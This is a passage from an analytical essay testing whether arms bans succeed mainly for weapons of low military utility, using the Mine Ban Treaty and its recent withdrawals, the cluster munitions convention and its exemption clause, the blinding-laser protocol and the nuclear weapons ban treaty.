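Belgium, Canada and Germany fit the selection version well. Belgium passed the first national ban on the mines in March 1995, and by early 1996 Austria, Canada, the Philippines and Switzerland had also renounced or suspended using them. According to the ICRC, all five had reviewed the military value of mines and found it too limited to justify the human cost. Belgium and Canada bordered only allies on land, so they would hardly have needed mines at home. Germany renounced the mines in 1996, after the end of the Cold War had removed its front line.

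Even in these countries, "little use for mines" was often the government's judgment rather than the army's. The ICRC listed Germany among the states whose political and military leaders seemed to disagree. In Canada, Friesen (1999) studied how losing anti-personnel mines would affect land operations, and described militaries as "understandably reluctant" to drop a weapon that has been in their doctrine for decades. Canada had signed the treaty nearly two years earlier and had destroyed its 92,551 mines.

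The Philippines was fighting insurgents when it gave up mines, but its army relied on moving quickly through the jungle and wanted the support of villagers, and it thought mines would help with neither. The Philippines still fits the selection version, which is about how much a weapon matters to a state rather than whether the state has enemies.

Australia fits less well because its government overruled an army that wanted to keep mines. The Strategist (2017), a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the army argued for their tactical value. Hugh White, a senior defence official at the time, recalled that three things swung the debate: mines were indiscriminate, Australian personnel had seen their effects while clearing them in Cambodia, and in Vietnam the enemy had dug up Australian mines and used them against Australian troops. However, the Vietnam experience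 is a military argument as much as a humanitarian one, and Australia has no land border to defend.

Finland is the hardest case. In 1995 its defence ministry described mines as essential to stopping an invasion. Blagden was not persuaded, because any attack would come from the east, by armoured forces with some of the best breaching equipment available. Finland still did not join the ban until 2012, as the selection version would predict for a state that valued its mines.

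Many other members seem to have given up nothing. Around 70 of the treaty's members are not among the 94 countries that have destroyed their stockpiles, and most of them presumably never had one. The Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined in 2025, are probably typical.

Membership in the Mine Ban Treaty is an imperfect guide to how much a state values mines. India has not joined, and supporters of mines say these weapons still have strategic value on its border with Pakistan. Yet India decided not to lay anti-personnel mines there in peacetime, even though they might have slightly reduced infiltration.

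The selection version describes the typical member of the landmine treaty fairly well, but it does not explain why governments that had kept mines for decades all gave them up within a few years.

### Did campaigners change the verdict on usefulness?

*The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) notes that in 1994 every state still considered landmines legal. Belgium banned them the following year, and by the end of 1997 more than 120 states had signed the treaty. The weapons almost certainly did not become less effective in those three years, so governments either came to think that mines were less useful than they had assumed or began to give more weight to the harm.

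In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), the political scientist Richard Price argues that many states still thought mines were useful but decided that the harm to people outweighed the benefit. Rutherford argues that campaigners also changed governments' beliefs about that benefit by "educating states about the limited military utility" of mines as well as their effects on civilians. He concedes that realists can explain which states signed, but argues that they cannot explain why a ban came up at all, since states that cared only about power would have had no reason to listen to campaigners.

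In Rutherford's account, campaigners first got governments and the public to see landmines as an important problem, mainly through victims' stories and shocking statistics. They then persuaded them to see a ban as the answer, by stressing that the suffering was out of all proportion to the military gain and exposing incoherent arguments by governments that wanted to keep mines. The timing also helped. A Canadian diplomat central to the negotiations said the arms control agenda was almost empty, so nothing else was competing for attention.

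The statistics were not always reliable. Rutherford writes that mines killed more than 24,000 people a year. The ICRC's figures from the same decade were 2,000 casualties a month, including about 900 deaths, or fewer than 11,000 deaths a year.

The two explanations predict different behaviour from defence ministries. If Price is right, the ministries should have kept defending mines and been overruled, as happened in Australia. His explanation also fits the United States, where Bromund says the armed forces' opinion of mines stayed the same from 2004 to 2022 while presidents changed the policy four times.

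If Rutherford is right, military assessments should have changed too. The reviews in Belgium, Canada and the other early movers fit his account. An open letter of April 1996, drafted by a campaigning veterans' group, may also fit it. In the letter, 14 retired American generals, including the Gulf War commander Norman Schwarzkopf, urged Clinton to lead the effort for a ban. But some officers doubted the mines' value before the campaign had achieved much. The head of the Swedish army, for example, said in 1994 that the mines were not vital to Sweden's defence.

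Both processes probably happened, in different countries. If campaigners can lower a weapon's perceived utility, then low utility is not a fixed fact that settles in advance which bans will work. But campaigners would find it much harder to talk down a weapon whose value armies could readily demonstrate. Armies had never carefully studied what anti-personnel mines achieved, so they had little evidence to offer when campaigners said the mines were of limited use. Rutherford himself claims this kind of influence mainly for weapons of "dubious military utility".

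### The withdrawals

Five states left the treaty over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. All five were still in the process of leaving when Landmine Monitor published its 2025 report on 1 December 2025, and Poland's exit was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Global Rift reports that NATO members on the eastern flank plan to lay mines again, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the latest casualties partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

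Ukraine instead declared the treaty suspended in July 2025, arguing that it could do so while fighting an international armed conflict. UN News (2025) mentions signs that Ukrainian forces have used drones to drop some of their mines.

The treaty's exit clause may explain why Ukraine chose suspension. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a state at war at that point stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine therefore could not have left while its war continued. The same clause gives a state that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as the five did.

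The five states' exits are the closest thing we have to a natural experiment, because the treaty stayed the same while some members' circumstances changed. How we interpret the exits depends on whether mines had become more effective or the states had simply become less willing to take risks.

Some evidence suggests that mines had become more effective, or at least that armies had learned more about them. Ukraine's foreign ministry says that Russia has gained "an asymmetric advantage" from its mass use of mines. Drones also offer a new way to lay them. But Tollefsen and Evans, weapons specialists at the ICRC, argue in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?* that new technology and the way armies now fight have made these mines much less relevant.

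The pattern of exits points more towards the threat from Russia. Every army could watch the war in Ukraine, so if the main lesson had been that mines work better than people thought, we would expect members in many regions to leave. Only states next to Russia or close to it did, though Norway, which has a short border with Russia, stayed in.

The timing fits this explanation less well. Ukraine says that Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014, yet none of the five states left the treaty until more than a decade later, when they all left within a few months of each other. Each may have found it easier to accept the criticism because the others were leaving too.

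A greater threat also raises a weapon's military utility. A mine that delays an attack by a few hours is of little use to a country that expects no attack, but it may be very useful to a small country waiting for its allies to arrive. So the withdrawals from the treaty support the selection version, even if the mines are no better than they were in 1997.

They also support Price's account over Rutherford's, at least for these five countries. A government that had become convinced mines were nearly useless would have had little reason to want them back when Russia became more dangerous, whereas one that thought them somewhat useful, but not enough to justify the harm, could easily change its mind as the danger grew.

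Most members stayed, probably because nothing comparable had happened to them. Many never had mines and would have to start buying them, which would do some harm to their reputation. Others face armed groups rather than invasion, and Blagden's cases suggest that mines are of little use to governments against such groups. Lebanon has had repeated wars with a stronger neighbour, yet it joined a few months after the five had left. This suggests that a serious threat does not always drive states away from the treaty.

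### Use, stockpiles and casualties

The treaty's clearest effect is on stockpiles, since nobody can lay or sell the mines its members destroyed. States worldwide still hold millions more, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

Clearance has also gone well, though slowly. Global Rift says that anti-personnel mines contaminated 99 states in 1999 and 57 in 2024. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 mines destroyed in 2025. Not all of this progress is due to the treaty. Bromund notes that the United States, which never joined, has given more than $4.2 billion since 1993 for clearing mines and destroying other weapons.

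Non-state armed groups are now also a large part of the problem. Landmine Monitor 2026 found that they had used mines in 12 countries, including Colombia, Nigeria and Pakistan. Governments negotiated the treaty to bind themselves, which gives armed groups little reason to stop.

The report counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026) gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured. *Landmine Casualties Hit 4-Year High as States Exit Ban Treaty* (Asharq Al-Awsat) gives 1,945 dead and 4,325 injured for 2024, so deaths hardly changed while injuries rose by about 14 per cent. About 84 per cent of the casualties in 2025 were civilians.

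Little can be learned about the withdrawals from these numbers, because most of the casualties occurred elsewhere. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, together just over half of the world total, and neither country belongs to the treaty. In Myanmar's civil war, both sides lay mines. In Syria, ABC News reports, casualties rose by more than 50 per cent as people returned home after the fall of the Assad government and encountered explosives left over from the war.

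Bromund argues that casualties depend on the number and ferocity of wars, not on the treaty. The long-term figures partly support him. Recorded casualties fell from 1999 to 2013 as several wars ended, then rose with the wars in Syria, Libya, Yemen and Ukraine, reaching 8,605 in 2016.

He also points out that the totals cover much more than factory-made anti-personnel mines. Those mines caused only 332 of the 6,897 casualties recorded in 2018, while improvised devices caused 3,789. The treaty also bans improvised devices that victims set off, but the people who make them mostly ignore it.

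Bromund concludes that the campaign is aimed at a weapon that hurts fewer than 500 people a year. But we would also expect few casualties from factory-made mines if the treaty had worked, since its members destroyed tens of millions of them and most states stopped laying them. Separating the treaty's effect from that of the wars would require comparing casualties from factory-made mines in similar wars before and after 1997. The early figures don't allow this comparison, because they are mostly estimates that don't distinguish one kind of device from another.

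## Cluster munitions and blinding lasers: bans that left substitutes legal

The treaties on cluster munitions and blinding lasers left armies with more substitutes than the landmine treaty did, which left them with fences, patrols and hand-fired Claymores. In both negotiations, governments defined the banned weapon so that they could keep some of the weapons most similar to it, which meant they gave up less military capability by joining.

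### What cluster munitions are for

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell, rocket or missile that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives called submunitions or bomblets. The American M26 rocket carries 644 of them. According to Human Rights Watch, a typical volley of six rockets spreads 3,864 bomblets over a one-kilometre radius, and each can pierce up to four inches of armour.

Armies value cluster munitions' wide coverage because they often know only roughly where a target is. Watts explains that one cluster munition can cover as much ground as dozens of ordinary ones, so an air force needs fewer flights to attack a large target. Moving vehicles are also easier to hit, since the munition only has to open over the area they are crossing. Pilots attacking anti-aircraft batteries can avoid the dangerous low-level runs that ordinary unguided bombs would require.

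Many bomblets, however, fail to explode and stay dangerous for years. About 270 million bomblets fell on Laos between 1964 and 1973, and Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026) reports that roughly 30 per cent failed, leaving some 80 million in the ground. The national clearance agency has dealt with 2.08 million explosive items of all kinds since 1996. At that pace, it would need more than a thousand years to clear the bomblets on its own.

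Duds have caused about three-quarters of the 24,800 or more casualties that campaigners have recorded since the 1960s, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). But Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) attributes 946 of the 1,063 casualties recorded in 2025 to the attacks themselves, nearly all of them in Ukraine. Civilians made up 87 per cent of that year's casualties. Cluster munitions that left no duds would therefore still hurt many civilians, because they hit everything in a wide area.

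### Failure rates in Lebanon

Israel fired as many as 4.6 million bomblets into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah in 2006. Unexploded bomblets may have killed 265 civilians there by 2009, and Watts reports that many believe this war tipped international opinion towards a ban.

Some of the bomblets were M85s, an Israeli design meant to solve the dud problem. The newer version has a second fuse that sets the bomblet off if the first fails. Manufacturers' tests had shown failure rates as low as 1 per cent. These results convinced Norway and many other countries to buy M85s, according to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation that campaigned for the ban.

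In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked how the M85 bomblet had performed in combat. They were a weapons consultant, the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment and an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid, so the study drew on military as well as campaigning expertise. Norwegian People's Aid's summary of the study, also titled *M85* (2007), puts the failure rate in combat at around 10 per cent.

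| Bomblet | Basis of the figure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| M85 | Manufacturers' tests | As low as 1% |
| M85 | Norwegian tests, 2006 | Slightly above 1% |
| M85 | Combat in Lebanon, 2006 | About 10% |
| M77 (carried by the M26 rocket) | Tests | 5–23% |
| Many of Israel's bomblets | Clearance experts' estimates, Lebanon, 2006 | About 25% on average |

The M77 range comes from Human Rights Watch, and the 25 per cent figure from its *Flooding South Lebanon*. Common Dreams (2007) gives a slightly lower range for the M85 in real conditions, 5 to 10 per cent.

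The Intercept overstates the gap between claim and performance. It compares the 10 per cent dud rate measured in Lebanon with a manufacturer's claim of less than 0.1 per cent, but that claim counted only "hazardous" duds. Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate* explains that these are duds whose fuse is in the armed position. A fair comparison uses the dud rate for all bomblets, which was about 1 per cent in tests and about 10 per cent in combat.

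Age may explain part of that difference, since the Israeli M85s were six or seven years older than the ones Norway tested. Field counts are also imprecise, because surveyors have to estimate how many bomblets landed and never find every dud. But armies fight with old ammunition, often over soft ground that makes fuses less reliable, so the combat figure is the better guide to what civilians will face. Even a true rate of 1 per cent would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of re release*.

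### The Oslo Process

Governments had discussed cluster munitions for years in the CCW without agreeing on much. In 2003 they adopted a protocol on unexploded ordnance in general, and in 2006 a proposal by 26 states for a protocol on cluster munitions failed to get consensus. Norway then surprised many delegates by proposing a separate treaty.

The talks that followed became known as the Oslo Process. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways the process differed from the CCW: states committed themselves to a shared goal before negotiating, worked to a two-year deadline, could vote, and let campaign groups take part. Watts adds that the rules strongly encouraged consensus but allowed a two-thirds vote if it failed. After conferences in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, governments agreed on the text in Dublin in May 2008.

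The shared goal left room for argument about which weapons to ban. The Wellington declaration, quoted in the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), called for a ban on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", which implied that some might be acceptable. Germany had proposed that states stop using cluster munitions only if their dangerous dud rate was 1 per cent or more. Based on its test results, the M85 would probably have fallen below that threshold.

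The Lebanon study was therefore a serious problem for governments that wanted to exempt reliable bomblets. If a bomblet could pass the test and then fail ten times as often in war, a treaty based on test results would protect few civilians. The negotiators instead set conditions on how a munition is built, which anyone with the technical drawings can check without firing it.

### The exemption clause

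The treaty defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes munitions that release flares, smoke or chaff (strips of material that confuse radar), munitions made only for air defence, and munitions that produce electrical or electronic effects.

Negotiators argued most about weapons that release explosives over ground targets. In the copy of the text published by the Parliament of Australia, such a weapon escapes the ban only if it meets all five of these conditions:

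- It contains fewer than ten submunitions, which limits both the area it can cover and the number of duds it can leave.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms. A standard 155 mm artillery shell weighs about 45 kilograms, so only a few submunitions of that size fit inside.
- Each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. It therefore needs a sensor and cannot simply spray an area.
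- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism, so that it blows itself up if it finds no target.
- Each also has an electronic self-deactivating feature. If the self-destruction fails, the submunition loses the power it needs to explode, for example because its battery runs flat.

Two European artillery shells, Germany's SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, fit this description closely. Each releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire a metal slug through the thin top armour of any vehicle they detect. Germany, France and Sweden wanted to keep such weapons, and all three have joined the treaty. Rheinmetall, one of the two companies behind the German shell, reproduces the exemption in its publication *Convention on cluster munitions*.

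Sensors alone do not make a weapon legal. The American CBU-97 bomb releases 40 small warheads that detect vehicles in a similar way, but 40 is far above the limit.

Article 21 also made joining easier for America's allies by letting members take part in military operations with states that might use cluster munitions. A NATO government could destroy its own stockpile and still fight alongside American forces that had kept theirs. Watts considers this provision essential to the treaty's acceptance in Dublin.

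The members nevertheless gave up a great deal of ammunition. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 42 members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million bomblets, and that no member has any declared stock left to destroy. Sensor-guided shells replaced only some of this capability, because they are designed to hit vehicles and are of little use against infantry spread over a field. But some armies were already replacing old cluster weapons with single-warhead precision weapons, so part of the stock would have gone anyway.

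### Use and transfers since 2022

Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions heavily, which armies fighting for survival would have little reason to do if the weapons were nearly useless. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) also lists Iran, Myanmar and Thailand as users between mid-2025 and mid-2026. None of the five countries belongs to the treaty, and no member is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since 2008.

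The United States has never joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but Congress has included a moratorium on exporting the weapons in every annual defence budget since 2009. President Biden bypassed it at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024 to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye seeks to transfer US cluster munitions to Ukraine* (2026) explains that the president can do this by declaring the aid vital to American security.

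Biden said in 2023 that the United States was sending Ukraine cluster munitions because Ukraine was running out of artillery ammunition and the United States was short of it too. Old bomblets became more useful, though no more effective, because there were too few ordinary shells to use instead. Ukraine promised in writing not to fire the American rounds in urban areas where civilians live, and Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions* reports that American officials say it has kept to its limits on use.

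In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye sell Ukraine another large batch of cluster munitions, containing more than 10 million bomblets. Most of the bomblets are in 47,000 artillery shells of a type the United States retired in 1994, along with the howitzers that fired them. Türkiye wants to get rid of old stock and spend the money on modernisation, while Ukraine wants more firepower. Military Periscope's *Turkey Plans Heavy Artillery and Missile Transfer to Ukraine* (2026) predicted that the deal would go through, because Congress was in recess for the whole period in which it could object.

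The Turkish sale shows that one weapon can have very different utility for two states. A surplus shell that costs Türkiye money to store is worth buying for a country at war, even with its high failure rate.

### Lithuania's withdrawal

Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, after passing a withdrawal law in July 2024 and giving notice that September. The Lithuanian government argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not rule out an effective weapon. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). The members' review paper, published by the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), describes the exit more mildly, as an exercise of national sovereignty, and reports that new members are joining more slowly. Only Vanuatu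 has joined since Lithuania left.

The other four countries that have left the landmine treaty had never joined the cluster munitions ban. Apart from Norway, nearly every NATO country that borders Russia either stayed out of the cluster munitions ban or abandoned it. This is strong evidence for the selection version, stronger than the landmine withdrawals alone, because most of these governments decided long before 2022.

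The exit, like the landmine withdrawals, is weaker evidence about how well the weapon works, because a government under threat may keep an option open without knowing whether it will use it.

### America's new cluster shell

In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million deal with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a new 155 mm cluster shell called the XM1208. The Intercept, which revealed the deal, calls it the Pentagon's largest purchase from an Israeli company in 18 years of available records. The contract record on HigherGov, a procurement database, lists a ceiling of $829.1 million, so the Pentagon could order about four times as much.

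The purchase follows a long attempt to make cluster munitions less harmful while keeping them. In 2008, the United States adopted a policy instead of joining the treaty: it would give up its failure-prone cluster munitions by 2019 and develop ones with a dud rate below 1 per cent. Development was slow, and in 2017 the Pentagon decided to keep the old ones until it had enough replacements. William Hartung, an arms industry researcher quoted by The Intercept, says the United States argued, among other things, that such weapons clear more ground in a war between massed armies.

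The XM1208 releases nine bomblets, one fewer than the treaty's limit of ten. Each explodes in the air and throws out 1,200 pieces of tungsten. The shell still does not qualify for the exemption, because a bomblet that sprays fragments does not engage a single target object. The Pentagon is buying a weapon with the area effect that the negotiators in Dublin set out to exclude. The army says the shell has passed all required tests, but nobody has published a failure rate from combat.

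Stigma from the treaty made this weapon harder to produce, but it did not stop a government that wanted it enough. Elbit, an earlier Israeli manufacturer, stopped making the shell after investors in countries that had signed the treaty objected. Production then moved to Tomer, which has no such restriction.

Evidence since 2022 contradicts the claim that cluster munitions generally have low military utility. Armies at war use them, and the United States, which has the richest army, is paying for a new kind. The evidence is still consistent with the narrower claim that the states that joined the ban were those with little need for the weapons, because most of them expected no large ground war, could fight beside American forces or had other weapons for the most important targets. However, UN News reports that 18 countries have stopped producing cluster munitions and that all but Argentina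 are members, so the treaty did attract states with something to lose.

### Laser weapons in the early 1990s

Armed forces use lasers to measure distances, mark targets and guide weapons. A laser can also destroy a tank's optical sensors, which leaves the tank intact but unable to aim. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) describe this as a unique capability and note that the same beam can injure the crew's eyes, which are usually unprotected.

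By the early 1990s some laser programmes targeted eyes as well as sensors. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* names China and the United States as the main developers. The US Army was working on a rifle-mounted laser, officially for use against enemy optics. A Chinese state company offered a portable laser, the ZM-87, at arms fairs in 1995. The ICRC warned governments that such weapons would cost no more than an ordinary rifle.

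Sweden had proposed a ban on blinding lasers at the original CCW talks, but other governments doubted that blinding a soldier was worse than killing one, and feared losing other uses of lasers. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts described how a laser can burn the retina or cause a small explosion inside the eye, and explained that medicine cannot restore the lost sight. The ICRC relied more on this expertise than on public shaming.

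The United States resisted regulation of blinding lasers until 1995. That September the Pentagon announced a policy against using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser soon afterwards. American diplomats then became leading supporters of a protocol, as long as it did not restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding or disabling optical devices.

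One reason for the change may have been the expectation that the weapon would spread. The report of the ICRC's 1991 meeting predicted that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years, after which their own soldiers would face them too. Human Rights Watch says this argument helped convince armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers. But Human Rights Watch campaigned for the ban and offers little direct evidence of how military planners reasoned, so the argument may have mattered less than the group suggests. The argument can apply even to a useful weapon, as long as its value depends heavily on the enemy not having it.

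### What Protocol IV forbids

France and Germany wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, whatever device an army used. The United States and Britain wanted to outlaw only weapons designed for that purpose. The narrower version prevailed in a closed meeting, and the CCW's members adopted it in Vienna in October 1995.

The resulting protocol forbids the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It covers injuries to "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. A laser that blinds only people looking through binoculars or a magnifying gunsight therefore falls outside the main ban. The protocol also excludes blindness that is an incidental or collateral effect of a laser's legitimate military use.

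Under the ban on blinding lasers, armies can still use dazzlers, which blind temporarily, as well as rangefinders, target markers and lasers that destroy sensors. They can even use lasers to kill, a result that Crootof calls "morally bizarre".

Supporters of the ban never intended to prohibit these other lasers. Sweden, its earliest advocate, told other governments that no modern armed force, including its own, would accept being denied laser technology. Japan, Italy and the European Union also insisted on protecting legitimate uses. The laser exemptions were therefore mostly a reassurance. The exemption for sensor-guided shells was more of a concession, since campaigners and some governments had wanted a complete ban on cluster munitions.

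### The dispute over precedent

In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch argues that the laser protocol is a model for banning autonomous weapons before anyone uses them. It finds that critics of each weapon warned about harm to civilians and about the weapon reaching terrorists or repressive governments. They also appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people under the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty applies.

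Governments disagreed about whether existing law already made blinding lasers illegal until a specific protocol settled the question. Many feared that a ban would hold back useful technology, but lasers have since become routine in weapons guidance and eye surgery. Human Rights Watch concludes that states can ban one application of a technology without losing its other uses. It acknowledges that blinding lasers would not have changed warfare much and that autonomous weapons might, but sees this as a reason to act sooner.

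Crootof replied within weeks that this difference makes the laser ban a poor precedent. States knew what they were giving up in 1995, because the effects of blinding lasers were limited and well understood. They also kept dazzlers, so they gave up nothing uniquely effective. She argued that autonomous weapons can work where a human could not survive or react in time, and that there was no agreed definition of them. She found that only one of her 12 traits favouring a ban, public engagement, clearly applied to autonomous weapons.

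Her account of the lasers is persuasive but slightly too simple. Dazzlers are not equivalent to blinding lasers, because a dazzled soldier can fight again once the effect wears off. Her example of dazzlers in use also comes from Iraq, years after the protocol. American resistance to regulation suggests that blinding lasers had some military value, although the Pentagon may mainly have been protecting its other lasers.

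Watts supports her on the main point. A blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, like a rifle, and can reach only targets that other direct-fire weapons can reach. But no rifle could match lasers at destroying sensors, and the protocol did not ban that use.

The lack of any known use of blinding lasers in war is weaker evidence that the ban worked than it seems. Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma may have discouraged even states outside the protocol from using them. But cluster munitions are stigmatized too, and states outside the treaty banning them have used them repeatedly. The simplest explanation for the difference is that armies wanted blinding lasers less. Stigma may still have helped, since armies gave up little by avoiding a weapon they hardly wanted.

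Human Rights Watch is right that a narrow ban can leave the underlying technology free to develop, whatever the weapon's value. This only works if governments can tell the forbidden application from the permitted ones. They could for lasers, because the definition depends on whether a weapon is designed to blind. Rosert and Sauer doubt that autonomous weapons form as clear a category.

### Low utility or a lower price?

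These cases seem to fit the low-utility explanation, since the members of both treaties kept other weapons that served many of the same military purposes. But a weapon's utility depends on which substitutes are lawful, and a treaty's drafters decide which ones are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army's ability to stop tanks scores 10 with cluster munitions, 8 with sensor-guided shells and 5 with ordinary shells. A treaty that bans both cluster munitions and sensor-guided shells lowers the army's score by 5, while one that exempts the sensor-guided shells lowers it by 2. Cluster munitions are equally effective in both cases, but the army loses less by giving them up when it can keep the sensor-guided shells. It can therefore be true of the same treaty both that the weapon had low utility and that the negotiators made the ban easier to accept.

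The negotiating record suggests that governments understood this. The United States supported the laser protocol only on the condition that it could keep other lasers, and Germany tried several ways of limiting the cluster munitions ban before accepting it. Nobody can prove that these governments would have refused a broader treaty, but they worked hard for exemptions that would have been pointless if the banned weapons and similar ones were all useless to them.

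An exemption is useful only if the exempted weapon does less harm, and a government could easily misjudge this, as the M85 shows. If the negotiators had accepted a 1 per cent dud rate in tests as grounds for exemption, member states could have kept the M85, which failed about ten times as often in war. The treaty would then have been easy to join mainly because it changed so little.

An exemption also can't preserve a weapon's military benefit when the same feature causes the harm. With lasers the two were easy to separate, because armies could measure distances and destroy sensors without setting out to blind anyone. With cluster munitions they were only partly separable. Sensor-guided shells can find a tank without endangering a whole village, but many commanders want to hit everything in a wide area, and doing so kills civilians. The states that most wanted area coverage stayed out of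 the treaty, even though it would have let them keep sensor-guided shells.

Substitutes also have to be available when a war comes. SMArt 155 and BONUS are complex and expensive, so a country running short of ordinary shells can't easily replace its bomblets with them. Watts predicted in 2015 that the holdouts would not join the cluster munitions ban until they changed their minds about the weapon's effectiveness or found a replacement. The US Army has developed a guided rocket to replace one full of bomblets. The new rocket's single warhead throws out about 180,000 tungsten fragments and leaves no bomblets behind. But the Army is also buying the XM1208, so it evidently doesn't regard the rocket as a replacement for every cluster munition.

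Neither treaty can refute the claim that a ban succeeds only if the weapon has low military utility, because a counterexample would need a valued weapon with no adequate lawful substitute. But if the claim is true, negotiators and engineers may be able to bring about low utility by writing a narrower definition or developing a less harmful weapon that does the same job.

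## Nuclear weapons: a ban no possessor has joined

Exemptions for similar weapons made it easier for governments to ban blinding lasers and cluster munitions. That approach would not have worked for nuclear weapons, because the governments that own them don't believe any other weapon could do the same job.

### What possessors think the weapons give them

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening devastating retaliation. TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty* reports that when the ban was adopted in July 2017, the three countries credited deterrence with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. The UK government's *UK statement on treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons* adds that Britain can't rule out future threats to itself or its NATO allies. American and French leaders, quoted by NEWS.am, also want NATO's nuclear forces to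 "prevent coercion", so that a nuclear-armed rival can't get its way by threats alone.

Large conventional forces are the nearest substitute for nuclear weapons, but they are expensive and can't stop nuclear missiles from destroying cities. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe how American officials in 1946 counted on atomic bombs because their postwar army was too small to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, told Congress that if such weapons existed, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most."

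Zaidi and Dafoe also note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, so it loses little by trimming a large arsenal. This may explain why the superpowers accepted limits on the size of their arsenals while no possessor has accepted the ban.

Status is harder to assess because governments seldom admit to wanting it. The UN Charter gave five states permanent seats on the Security Council in June 1945, weeks before the first atomic test, so they did not get those seats by having the bomb. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises the same five as nuclear-weapon states, which can make the bomb look like a mark of great-power rank.

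Spending is better evidence of how much possessors value the weapons. *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*, published by ICAN, the campaign group that led the push for the treaty, puts the nine possessors' spending at $118.8 billion in 2025. The United States spent over $69 billion, more than the other eight combined. Habit and pressure from contractors may explain some of this, but governments probably wouldn't spend so much on weapons they thought they could easily replace.

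### The 2017 treaty and the states that stayed away

Negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons opened at the UN in March 2017 and ended on 7 July. According to Exchange Monitor, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nuclear-armed states that boycotted the talks. The treaty came into force in 2021.

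The treaty has 75 members and 26 further signatories, so at least 21 of the states that voted for it have neither signed nor joined.

Most of America's allies have no nuclear weapons to dismantle, but joining the ban would make it hard for them to keep relying on American ones, because members may not help or encourage anyone to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The cluster munitions convention, by contrast, gave allies an exception for joint operations. Even Japan, the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons, has not joined the nuclear ban. This supports the selection version.

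The treaty's first Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), condemns "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts". Members could agree on that point more easily because the states that depend on deterrence had not joined.

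### The possessors' objections

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including Russia and China, set out their objections to the ban in October 2018 in the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UK government. They argued that it ignores the security situation, undermines the NPT and will not eliminate "a single weapon". They preferred gradual disarmament, which they said had already cut stockpiles deeply. In a speech at the UN, the UK government added that the ban does not address the technical challenges of disarmament.

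The states that predict the ban won't eliminate any weapons have been right so far, but mainly because they refuse to join it. The case for gradual steps has weakened since 2018. allAfrica reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that the NPT's latest review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement. The world's stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads is expected to grow.

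The technical objection is more serious. Article 36's *Constructive engagement with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, by a British group that supports the ban, explains that negotiators postponed detailed verification plans until states with stockpiles joined. This makes some sense, since those states know most about their own warheads and would have to let inspectors in. But a possessor therefore can't know in advance how well it could check on its rivals. Article 36 also calls the claim that the treaty threatens the NPT a common misconception.

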